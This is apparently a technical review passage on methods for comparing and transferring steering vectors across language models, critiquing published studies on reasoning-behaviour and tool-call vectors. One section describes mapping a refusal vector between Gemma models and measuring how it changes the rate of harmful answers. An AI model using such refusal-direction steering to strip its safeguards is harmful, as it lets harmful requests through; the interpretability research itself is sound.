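A high cosine between vectors from two versions of one model is evidence that training moved their activations in the same direction, if it is clearly higher than the cosine for harmless fine-tuning on similar data. A successful swap is evidence that the recipient responds to the donor's direction. To show that the recipient relies on that direction, the researcher has to ablate it in the recipient, as Soligo and colleagues did.

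### Learning a map between models

For models with different axes, a researcher can learn how activations in one correspond to activations in the other. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run both models on the same large collection of ordinary text.
2. Choose a layer in each, usually at a similar relative depth, and record both activations for every token.
3. Find the matrix $A$ and offset $p$ that best predict the target model's activation from the source model's:

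$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + p.$$

4. Multiply the source model's steering vector by $A$ and add the result to the target model's activations.

The offset plays no part in the last step. If $a$ and $b$ are the source model's means for the behaviour and reference texts, the map sends them to $Aa + p$ and $Ab + p$, and subtracting gives

$$(Aa + p) - (Ab + p) = A(a - b).$$

For example, suppose $A$ turns $(x, y)$ into $(y, 2x, x + y)$ and the offset is $(10, 0, 0)$. The means $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ then become $(11, 6, 4)$ and $(11, 2, 2)$. Their difference is $(0, 4, 2)$, which equals $A$ applied to the original difference, $(2, 0)$. Adding the offset to this vector by mistake would give $(10, 4, 2)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the correct vector. This mistake would also make vectors for unrelated behaviours look alike, since they would all contain the same offset.

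#### Small and large versions of Gemma

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tried this with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The smaller model has 2,304 numbers per activation and the larger has 3,584, so $A$ contains about 8.3 million numbers. They fitted it on ten million tokens. (Their formula for a mapped vector includes the offset, which should have dropped out.)

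A refusal vector was computed in each of the two models from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then mapped to the other model. In both directions, the mapped vector changed the rate of harmful answers about as much as the receiving model's own vector did. However, each rate came from only 15 responses. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points, so the test could have missed a substantial loss of effect from the mapping.

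A second test used the multiple-choice questions of Tan and colleagues. Bello and colleagues steered the larger model with its own vector and with the mapped one, and measured the gap between the scores for the two answers. For most behaviours, the gaps under the two vectors were highly correlated across questions. But the same model answered the same questions both times, so the correlation would have been high even if neither vector had any effect. Subtracting the unsteered gap from each result before computing the correlation would show whether the two vectors had similar effects.

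They also report that a linear map can predict the smaller model's sparse autoencoder features from the larger model's. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, and the total error of the prediction was about 114. If each feature direction has length 1, as is usual, predicting zero for everything would give an error of $\sqrt{16384}$, or 128. With 3,584 inputs to fit, least squares would reduce this to about

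$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{3584}{16384}} \approx 113$$

even if the two sets of features were unrelated. The reported error is therefore what chance would give. Two autoencoders number their features in arbitrary order, so there was no reason to expect feature 12 in one to match feature 12 in the other. Random matrices gave much larger errors in the study, possibly because their rows were longer.

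The refusal result is thus the main evidence here. It comes from two models of different sizes from the same family, which share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Bello and colleagues leave open whether vectors transfer between families, and mention other work that found mixed or negative results for maps of this kind.

#### A map from the vocabulary

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models without running either on any text. Models from one family share a vocabulary, so the researchers took the output vectors of the same 100,000 tokens in both models and found the matrix that best predicted one set from the other. They then applied this matrix to steering vectors from the middle layers.

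They mapped vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility and sycophancy, from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion-parameter version. As steering strength changed, the probability of the behaviour usually changed much as it did with the larger model's own vector. They also subtracted mapped toxicity vectors in four sizes of GPT-2, using 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Toxicity usually fell about as much as it did with the receiving model's own vector.

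A map from output vectors should work best for behaviours that depend on particular words. When the vector for preferring immediate rewards was mapped from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one, it pointed towards the tokens "immediate" and "simpler". In a later layer, its opposite pointed towards "wait". It is less obvious why the map should work for something the model has not yet begun to turn into words. Lee and colleagues suggest that the residual stream carries part of what steering adds to an early layer through to the last one.

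Their test was also limited to models within the same family, and families differ in how similar the geometry of output vectors is across model sizes. The geometry agreed closely across sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3 but poorly across sizes of Gemma 2. Bello and colleagues still transferred a refusal vector between Gemma models using a map fitted on activations, so disagreement between output vectors does not rule out a usable map between middle layers.

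#### Choosing and testing a map

A map with a larger prediction error can be better for mapping directions. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, an unrestricted linear map had a mean squared error of 0.44 and a rotation had 0.69, but the rotation found the matching representation more often. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for steering: vectors mapped by a rotation kept much of the effect of the recipient model's own vectors, while those mapped by linear regression worked less well and less consistently. A likely reason is that regression shrinks directions that are hard to predict, which changes the angles between vectors, while a rotation preserves those angles.

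The map should be fitted on different texts from the ones used to compute the vectors. If there are fewer texts than numbers per activation, a linear map can usually predict every target activation perfectly. It will then turn the source model's mean difference into exactly the target model's, even if the two models represent the texts in unrelated ways. Fitting a map directly to steering vectors causes the same problem. A linear map can usually send 1,000 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions to any other 1,000 vectors, so it would fit just as well if the vectors were paired incorrectly.

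A map fitted on general text can transfer a steering vector from one model to another. If the mapped vector steers the recipient as well as the recipient's own vector does, this is evidence that the behaviour has a corresponding direction in both models. The mapped vector should also steer the behaviour better than mapped vectors for unrelated behaviours do. The two models may still compute the behaviour differently, because the test compares only one direction at one layer of each.

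### Comparing patterns of similarity

A researcher can avoid the problem of axes by comparing cosines instead of vectors. The researcher computes the cosine between every pair of concept vectors within each model, then correlates the two lists of cosines. Neuroscientists call this method representational similarity analysis. Rotating a model's activation space doesn't change the cosines within it, and the two models can have different widths.

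Two toy models each have two numbers per activation and vectors for joy, calm, fear and anger. These vectors point at 0, 40, 150 and 180 degrees in the first model and at 90, 150, 240 and 280 degrees in the second.

| Pair | Cosine in model 1 | Cosine in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and calm | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Joy and fear | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Joy and anger | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| Calm and fear | −0.34 | 0.00 |
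| Calm and anger | −0.77 | −0.64 |
| Fear and anger | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.97, and the six pairs are in the same order in both. Comparing the models' vectors directly would not show this similarity, because the two vectors for joy are perpendicular.

Four concepts are too few for a firm conclusion. There are only 24 ways to assign the names to the second model's vectors, so even the best possible match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries.

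#### A thousand concepts in three models

Scherbakov and colleagues made this comparison with their 1,036 concept pairs, which give 536,130 cosines per model. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and matched layers by relative depth. The models' tables of cosines agreed strongly throughout the middle third of the layers.

The overall correlation could be high even if a few concepts had different neighbours in different models, so they also compared each concept's list of 1,035 cosines between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, and nine concepts in ten exceeded 0.967. Finding an exact closed-form solution was among the least similar concepts, at 0.868, while dispositions such as active listening exceeded 0.994. They conclude that, for broad questions about which concepts are neighbours, one of these models can be used in place of the others.

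All three models processed the same stories, though, so the agreement may partly come from the texts. Word counts alone distinguished stories about a concept from stories about its opposite with a median AUROC of 0.986. If stories about compassion and generosity use similar words, any model that represents words will give those concepts similar vectors.

For each of ten concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of the contrast with neutral nouns. The new vectors had cosines with the originals of 0.94 to 0.98 for eight of the concepts, 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for a concept about utilitarian arguments. So the vectors do not depend mainly on a few distinctive words, but the two sides still differ in many words besides the 60 that were replaced. A more direct check would be to build the same table of cosines from word counts and test how well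 it predicts the tables from the models.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares how closely language models agree with each other and how closely they agree with older word vectors, which record only which words occur together. It also compares the agreement among models with results from scrambled text. It concludes that the models share more than these surface statistics.

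*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a shorter list of 21 emotions. The tables from five small models agree about as closely as tables from repeated runs of one procedure would. The paper does not determine whether this agreement comes from the training objective or from something else the models have in common.

#### What agreement between tables supports

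Agreement between tables supports the claim that two models arrange a set of concepts similarly, at least for the texts in the study. It does not provide a vector that works in both models or show that they express the concepts alike. In the story study, the 20 words that each concept's vector promoted most had an average overlap of only 0.028 between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was well above the chance level of 0.001, but a concept's overlap was unrelated to how closely its cosines agreed.

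*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two models having similar tables of cosine similarities is different from having a good linear map between them. A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the cosines, so steering vectors could transfer accurately between two models even if their tables are rather different.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) found that models' predictions are more alike than the arrangement of their activations. Across ten models, the distances between next-token predictions for the same texts had an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee similar tables. Tan and colleagues found that two models are steerable on largely the same behaviours, but the models'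 internal geometry could still be quite different.

#### Similarity from chance and from a shared mean

Many measures of similarity between models are above zero even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for several popular measures the chance level grows with $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so wider models look more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence of large models on a common overall geometry disappeared, but the models still agreed about which examples are close neighbours.

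The plain correlation between two tables of cosines avoids part of this problem. If a researcher shuffles the concept names in one table, each pair of concepts is equally likely to be matched with any pair in the other table, so the correlation averaged over all shuffles is exactly zero. But individual shuffles can give values well above zero, especially for short lists of concepts, because each concept affects many cosines.

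Gröger and colleagues describe another effect that can still inflate the correlation. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers. If chance correlations were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would average about 0.32. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

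The remedy is to shuffle the concept names many times, repeat the whole search for the best layers each time, and compare the real result with the shuffled results. Each shuffle must move a concept's entire row and column together, rather than moving individual cosines. This tests whether the match between concepts matters, but not whether the models or the shared texts produced it.

A mean shared by a model's vectors can further distort its table of cosines. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares a model's representations with predictions of them, and first subtracts each set's own mean because otherwise "the shared offset would dominate every similarity". When comparing tables of cosines from two models, the same problem can be avoided by subtracting each model's mean vector before computing its cosines.

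An offset can reverse the order of similarities. Suppose four emotions have mean activations of $(10, 1)$ for pleased, $(10, 4)$ for overjoyed, $(10, -1)$ for annoyed and $(10, -4)$ for furious. The cosine is 0.96 between pleased and overjoyed but 0.98 between pleased and annoyed, because the two milder emotions lie close to the direction of the offset. Subtracting the overall mean, $(10, 0)$, changes these cosines to 1 and −1. If a second model had the same four points without the offset, the correlation between the two models' tables of cosines would be only 0.50, although the emotions are arranged identically.

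Mean-difference vectors can contain the same kind of offset if they all subtract one unusual reference set. The story study avoids this because each concept has its own opposite. If the vectors do share a reference set, a researcher can subtract the average of each model's vectors before computing the cosines. With only a few vectors, this subtraction creates the artificial negative cosines described earlier, so the shuffled comparisons need it too.

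## Checking two published comparisons step by step

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) compared vectors for several reasoning behaviours, and Chen and colleagues compared vectors for three kinds of tool call. Both teams concluded that the behaviours are mostly separate inside the model. In both cases, the steering results are better evidence for this than the cosine similarities.

### Five reasoning behaviours

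Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Venhoff and colleagues gave 500 tasks, ranging from maths to lateral thinking, to versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. GPT-4o then labelled each passage as one of six behaviours: initialising (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, estimating uncertainty ("Hmm, let's see.") or backtracking, which often starts with "Wait". The table gives the cosines they report for five of the six behaviours.

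| Pair | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking and uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Backtracking and deduction | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty and deduction | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Adding knowledge and deduction | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Initialising and backtracking | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Initialising and uncertainty | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Adding knowledge and backtracking | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Initialising and adding knowledge | 0.17 | 0.23 |
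| Adding knowledge and uncertainty | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Initialising and deduction | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Venhoff and colleagues call these directions "largely orthogonal" and take them as support for distinct mechanisms. That description overstates how separate the directions in the top three rows are. At a cosine of 0.78, 61% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

#### The reference

The steering vector for each behaviour is the average activation over the token before each labelled passage and the passage itself, up to ten tokens, minus an average over the full dataset. The formula does not make clear which tokens the second average covers, but presumably it covers all of them.

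If the reference were the plain average of five equidistant categories, unrelated behaviours would have a cosine of −0.25. But an average over the dataset gives more weight to common behaviours, and deduction makes up about 52% of sentences in these models, against 9% for uncertainty and 4% for backtracking. Let $w_i$ be the share of category $i$ and $S$ the sum of all the squared shares. For equidistant categories, the expected cosine is then

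$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{S - w_i - w_j}{\sqrt{(1 - 2w_i + S)(1 - 2w_j + S)}}.$$

If the reported shares are rescaled to add up to 100%, the cosine should be about +0.18 between backtracking and uncertainty, and about −0.44 between backtracking and deduction. The reference lies close to deduction, so the vectors for the rarer behaviours all point away from deduction.

The measured cosines don't fit this, because they are all positive. When the reference is a weighted average of the categories, the weighted vectors add up to zero, so each vector must have a negative cosine with at least one other. The table of cosines omits the vector for testing examples, so only that vector could have the required negative cosines with the others. It would have to be nearly nine times as long as the deduction vector.

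More likely, all five vectors share a component unrelated to reasoning. The behaviour averages mostly cover the openings of passages, while the reference covers every token, so each vector probably contains the difference between the start of a sentence and the rest of it. This raises every cosine, and the dataset average lowers some of them. Without knowing the size of either effect, we can't tell whether 0.12 is low or 0.68 is high. Subtracting the average over the openings of all labelled passages would remove the first effect, and the formula above would then give a rough chance level.

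The ranking of the pairs is more informative than their cosine values. Frequency alone predicts similar cosines, 0.09 to 0.19, for every pair in the table that doesn't involve deduction, so it doesn't explain why backtracking and uncertainty are the closest pair in both models. Proximity in the text might explain it, because models often express doubt just before they backtrack, and the activation at the start of a backtracking passage already reflects that doubt.

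#### Labels, layers and noise

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages. Even a correct label may describe a chance event. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model restarted from the same point in its reasoning may backtrack on one run and not on the next. It proposes regenerating from each point several times and keeping only the points where the behaviour consistently returns, since the others dilute the vector.

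Some of the compared vectors come from different layers. In Llama-8B, the team selected layer 12 for all four behaviours they steered. In Qwen-14B, they selected layer 29 for backtracking and uncertainty but layer 24 for adding knowledge. They computed the cosines at the selected layers, so the low values for adding knowledge in Qwen may partly reflect this five-layer gap. They list no layer for initialising or deduction. The mismatch probably matters little, since Llama shows much the same ranking.

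The comparison doesn't report a noise ceiling. With about 28 sentences per chain, the 500 chains contain about 14,000 sentences, of which some 550 are backtracking, so the ceiling may well be high. Splitting the 500 tasks in half and comparing the vectors from each half would have measured it. Splitting by type of task would also be useful, in case the models backtrack mainly on maths puzzles.

#### What the steering shows

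Venhoff and colleagues steered with four of the vectors on 50 new tasks. In all three models, adding a vector made the corresponding behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent. This is the best part of the paper because it tests both directions on tasks that were not used to compute the vectors.

They also rely on it to explain away the high cosine similarity between the uncertainty and backtracking vectors, writing that steering shows "fundamentally different mechanisms". But the published results include only each vector's effect on its own behaviour. In Qwen-14B the two vectors came from the same layer and had the same length, so adding the uncertainty vector moves activations 78% as far along the backtracking direction as adding the backtracking vector does. It could easily increase backtracking too. The results also lack a random direction for comparison,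 although each vector was as long as the average activation, which makes adding it a large change.

The paper's one full example suggests that there may be effects off the diagonal, where the vector for one behaviour changes another. It applies the vector for adding knowledge to a question about drawing hearts from a deck of cards. Without steering, about a quarter of the labelled passages added knowledge. Adding the vector raised this to 8 of 13. Subtracting it gave 2 of 8, about the same share as without steering, but both expressions of uncertainty disappeared, and the model miscounted the cards that aren't hearts as 27 instead of 39. One example is weak evidence, and a full matrix would have shown whether it was typical.

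Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They looked at the moments when a model proposes an answer and may then either stop or start checking. They built a confidence vector by appending a sentence asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracting the mean activation after low ratings from the mean after high ones. They built a commitment vector by subtracting the mean activation at earlier proposals from the mean at final ones. They then tested each vector on both outcomes. The table gives the difference between subtracting and adding each vector.

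| Model | Vector | Probability that the next word signals backtracking | Stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment vector did, but the commitment vector barely changed stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.028 in the layers around the confidence vector's best layer. Someone who tested each vector only on its own behaviour would have found two working vectors nearly at right angles and reported two separate mechanisms.

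The two vectors come from different token positions, one at the end of the added sentence and the other at the end of the proposal, which makes their low cosine less surprising. The transfer may work in only one direction because the commitment vector acts mostly on the choice of the next word. Subtracting it promotes tokens such as "However" and "But", and in Olmo adding it promotes the marker that ends the reasoning. The confidence vector had effects beyond the next word. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding it after a mid-chain proposal, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

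This result doesn't directly test the vectors of Venhoff and colleagues, because stating confidence on a scale is different from writing "Hmm", but it makes separate mechanisms for doubt and backtracking less likely. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. One vector for confident reasoning greatly reduced both reflection and backtracking in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. However, that vector acted at the last layer, where it may only have replaced "Wait" and "Alternatively" with other words.

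The claim that a direction controls backtracking has stronger support. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a backtracking vector that works without directly promoting backtracking words. According to a LessWrong post on the same work, the vector came from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and induced backtracking in the reasoning model that Venhoff and colleagues also used, but not in the base model.

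The evidence therefore supports only the part of their conclusion that says these vectors control the behaviours they were built for. It is still unclear whether uncertainty and backtracking have different mechanisms, and the later evidence somewhat favours a link. Adding knowledge is more likely to have a separate mechanism, but settling either question requires the missing entries of the matrix.

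### Three kinds of tool call

Chen and colleagues computed vectors for running code, searching the web and asking the user a question. The cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.324 to 0.643 across five models, and the vectors' largest coordinates had little overlap. They concluded that "tool-type specificity is the dominant structure".

Much of the design is careful. The activations come from the hash marks that open each heading, which are the same whether the heading introduces reasoning or a tool. Subtracting within each solution before averaging largely cancels out the topic. All three vectors for a model come from the same layer.

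The vectors share a kind of reference, the reasoning headings. Each tool has its own sample of headings, so the sampling errors are separate, but the chance level is still 0.5 if the means are equidistant. Some measured cosines are above 0.5 and others are below it. The instructions also required every solution to begin with a reasoning heading, so all three vectors partly contrast early positions with later ones.

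The missing number is the noise ceiling. Each tool had only 20 solutions, all written by GPT-4o and not by the models under study. If the differences from two solutions have an average cosine of $c$, the reliability of a vector computed from $n$ of them is about

$$r = \frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}.$$

For 20 solutions, the ceiling is 0.90 when $c$ is 0.3 but 0.69 when $c$ is 0.1. If $c$ were 0.1, the highest measured cosine, 0.643, would be close to the ceiling, and code and search would be nearly indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues found that activations at tool headings varied widely in how well they aligned with the vector, often falling into two groups, so $c$ could plausibly be low.

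#### Counting the largest coordinates

As a second measure, they listed the 10% of coordinates with the largest absolute values in each vector. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of coordinates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.108 to 0.228 for pairs of tools and 0.042 to 0.068 for all three together.

These numbers look small, but the chance values are much smaller. If each list is a random share $p$ of the coordinates, the expected similarities for two and three lists are about

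$$J_2 = \frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2}, \qquad J_3 = \frac{p^3}{1-(1-p)^3}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the Jaccard values expected by chance are 0.053 for two lists and 0.004 for three, so the three-way overlap is more than ten times chance. In Mistral-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, about 62 are on all three lists, compared with about four expected by chance. Jaccard values can also look low even when the overlap is substantial, since a value of 0.228 means that 37% of the coordinates on each list are also on the other.

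Random lists are too easy a comparison, for the same reason that random directions are. Vectors with a positive cosine tend to be large in the same coordinates. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 have overlaps of about 0.14 for pairs and 0.04 for all three. A shared reference alone could therefore produce most of what Chen and colleagues measured. Their three-way overlap reaches 0.068, and the excess over 0.04 may come from a few coordinates that are large in almost any vector from these models.

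Unlike the cosine, the overlap also depends on the choice of axes. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ have a cosine of 0.96, but if we list only the largest coordinate of each, the lists don't overlap, because it is the second coordinate in one and the first in the other. For $(4, 3)$ and $(4, -3)$, the lists overlap completely even though the cosine is only 0.28. Unless the individual coordinates mean something, there is little reason to count shared ones when the cosine is available.

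#### The test that would decide

The steering experiments show that the code vector affects tool use and not just the wording of a heading. In Llama-3.1-8B, it still removed 70% of calls after Chen and colleagues renamed the code heading "Action_B", and 64% when the model had to announce its actions in a different format, JSON. In Llama-3.1-70B, steering with it left an average of 0.24 calls per maths problem, compared with 1.68 for a random direction of the same length. (That comparison lacks the unsteered rate on the same problems, so the random direction's own effect is unknown.)

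But they tested each steering vector only on the task for its own tool. The code vector should also reduce searches and questions to the user if the model first decides whether to call any tool and then chooses one, but not if each tool has its own mechanism. Running all nine combinations of vector and task, plus random vectors on each task, would test this.

The transfer test for search may be uninformative if the search vector has little effect on search itself (a weak diagonal). Adding the search vector reduced tool calls per question from 1.67 to 1.12 in Mistral-7B, but barely changed them in Mistral-Nemo, from 1.19 to 1.20. If the code vector also failed to reduce tool calls on the search questions in Mistral-Nemo, that would not show that search is separate from code.

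The final-response heading at the end of each solution provides a better reference, because it is neither reasoning nor a tool. Subtracting the mean at these headings from the mean at reasoning headings gives a fourth vector. If its cosines with the tool vectors are also around 0.5, the three tools mostly share a contrast with reasoning, or with the start of the solution. Much lower cosines would mean that the tools share something specific to tools.

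Subtracting one tool's mean from another's avoids the shared reference. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses such differences to switch a model from one tool to another. This tests how the model chooses between tools, but not whether a single mechanism makes it call a tool in the first place. At the last layer, steering at the end of the prompt can change only the first token of the reply, so it can't switch the model from "get_weather" to "get_news", because both names begin with the same token.

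For now, the code vector clearly controls calls to run code, but we can't use the cosines and overlaps to distinguish tools that share a mechanism from tools that share only a reference. The tools may have "little in common", but the published numbers don't favour that reading over others.

### What a comparison should report

Most of the gaps in these two papers would take a sentence or a small table to fill. A reader needs the following, in this order:

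1. **Texts and labels.** Who or what wrote the examples, how the researchers identified the behaviour, and how often the labels were wrong.
2. **Reference.** Which texts and which tokens went into the subtracted mean, and whether several vectors share it.
3. **Layer and token position.** One choice for all the vectors, or the cosine at every layer.
4. **Noise ceiling.** The number of independent units, the width of the activations and the reliability of each vector. Varshney asks for $\kappa$ beside every cosine, or at least the sample size and the width.
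5. **Chance level.** The cosines that the same procedure gives for unrelated behaviours.
6. **The cosines, with the vectors' lengths.** A cosine can't reveal that one vector is much shorter than another.
7. **The full steering and ablation matrix.** Every vector on every behaviour, with unsteered scores and random vectors.
8. **The smallest difference the study could have detected.** Varshney recommends writing "no detected movement" in place of "preservation" unless a test shows that any change is smaller than a margin set in advance. The same goes for a claim that two behaviours share a direction.
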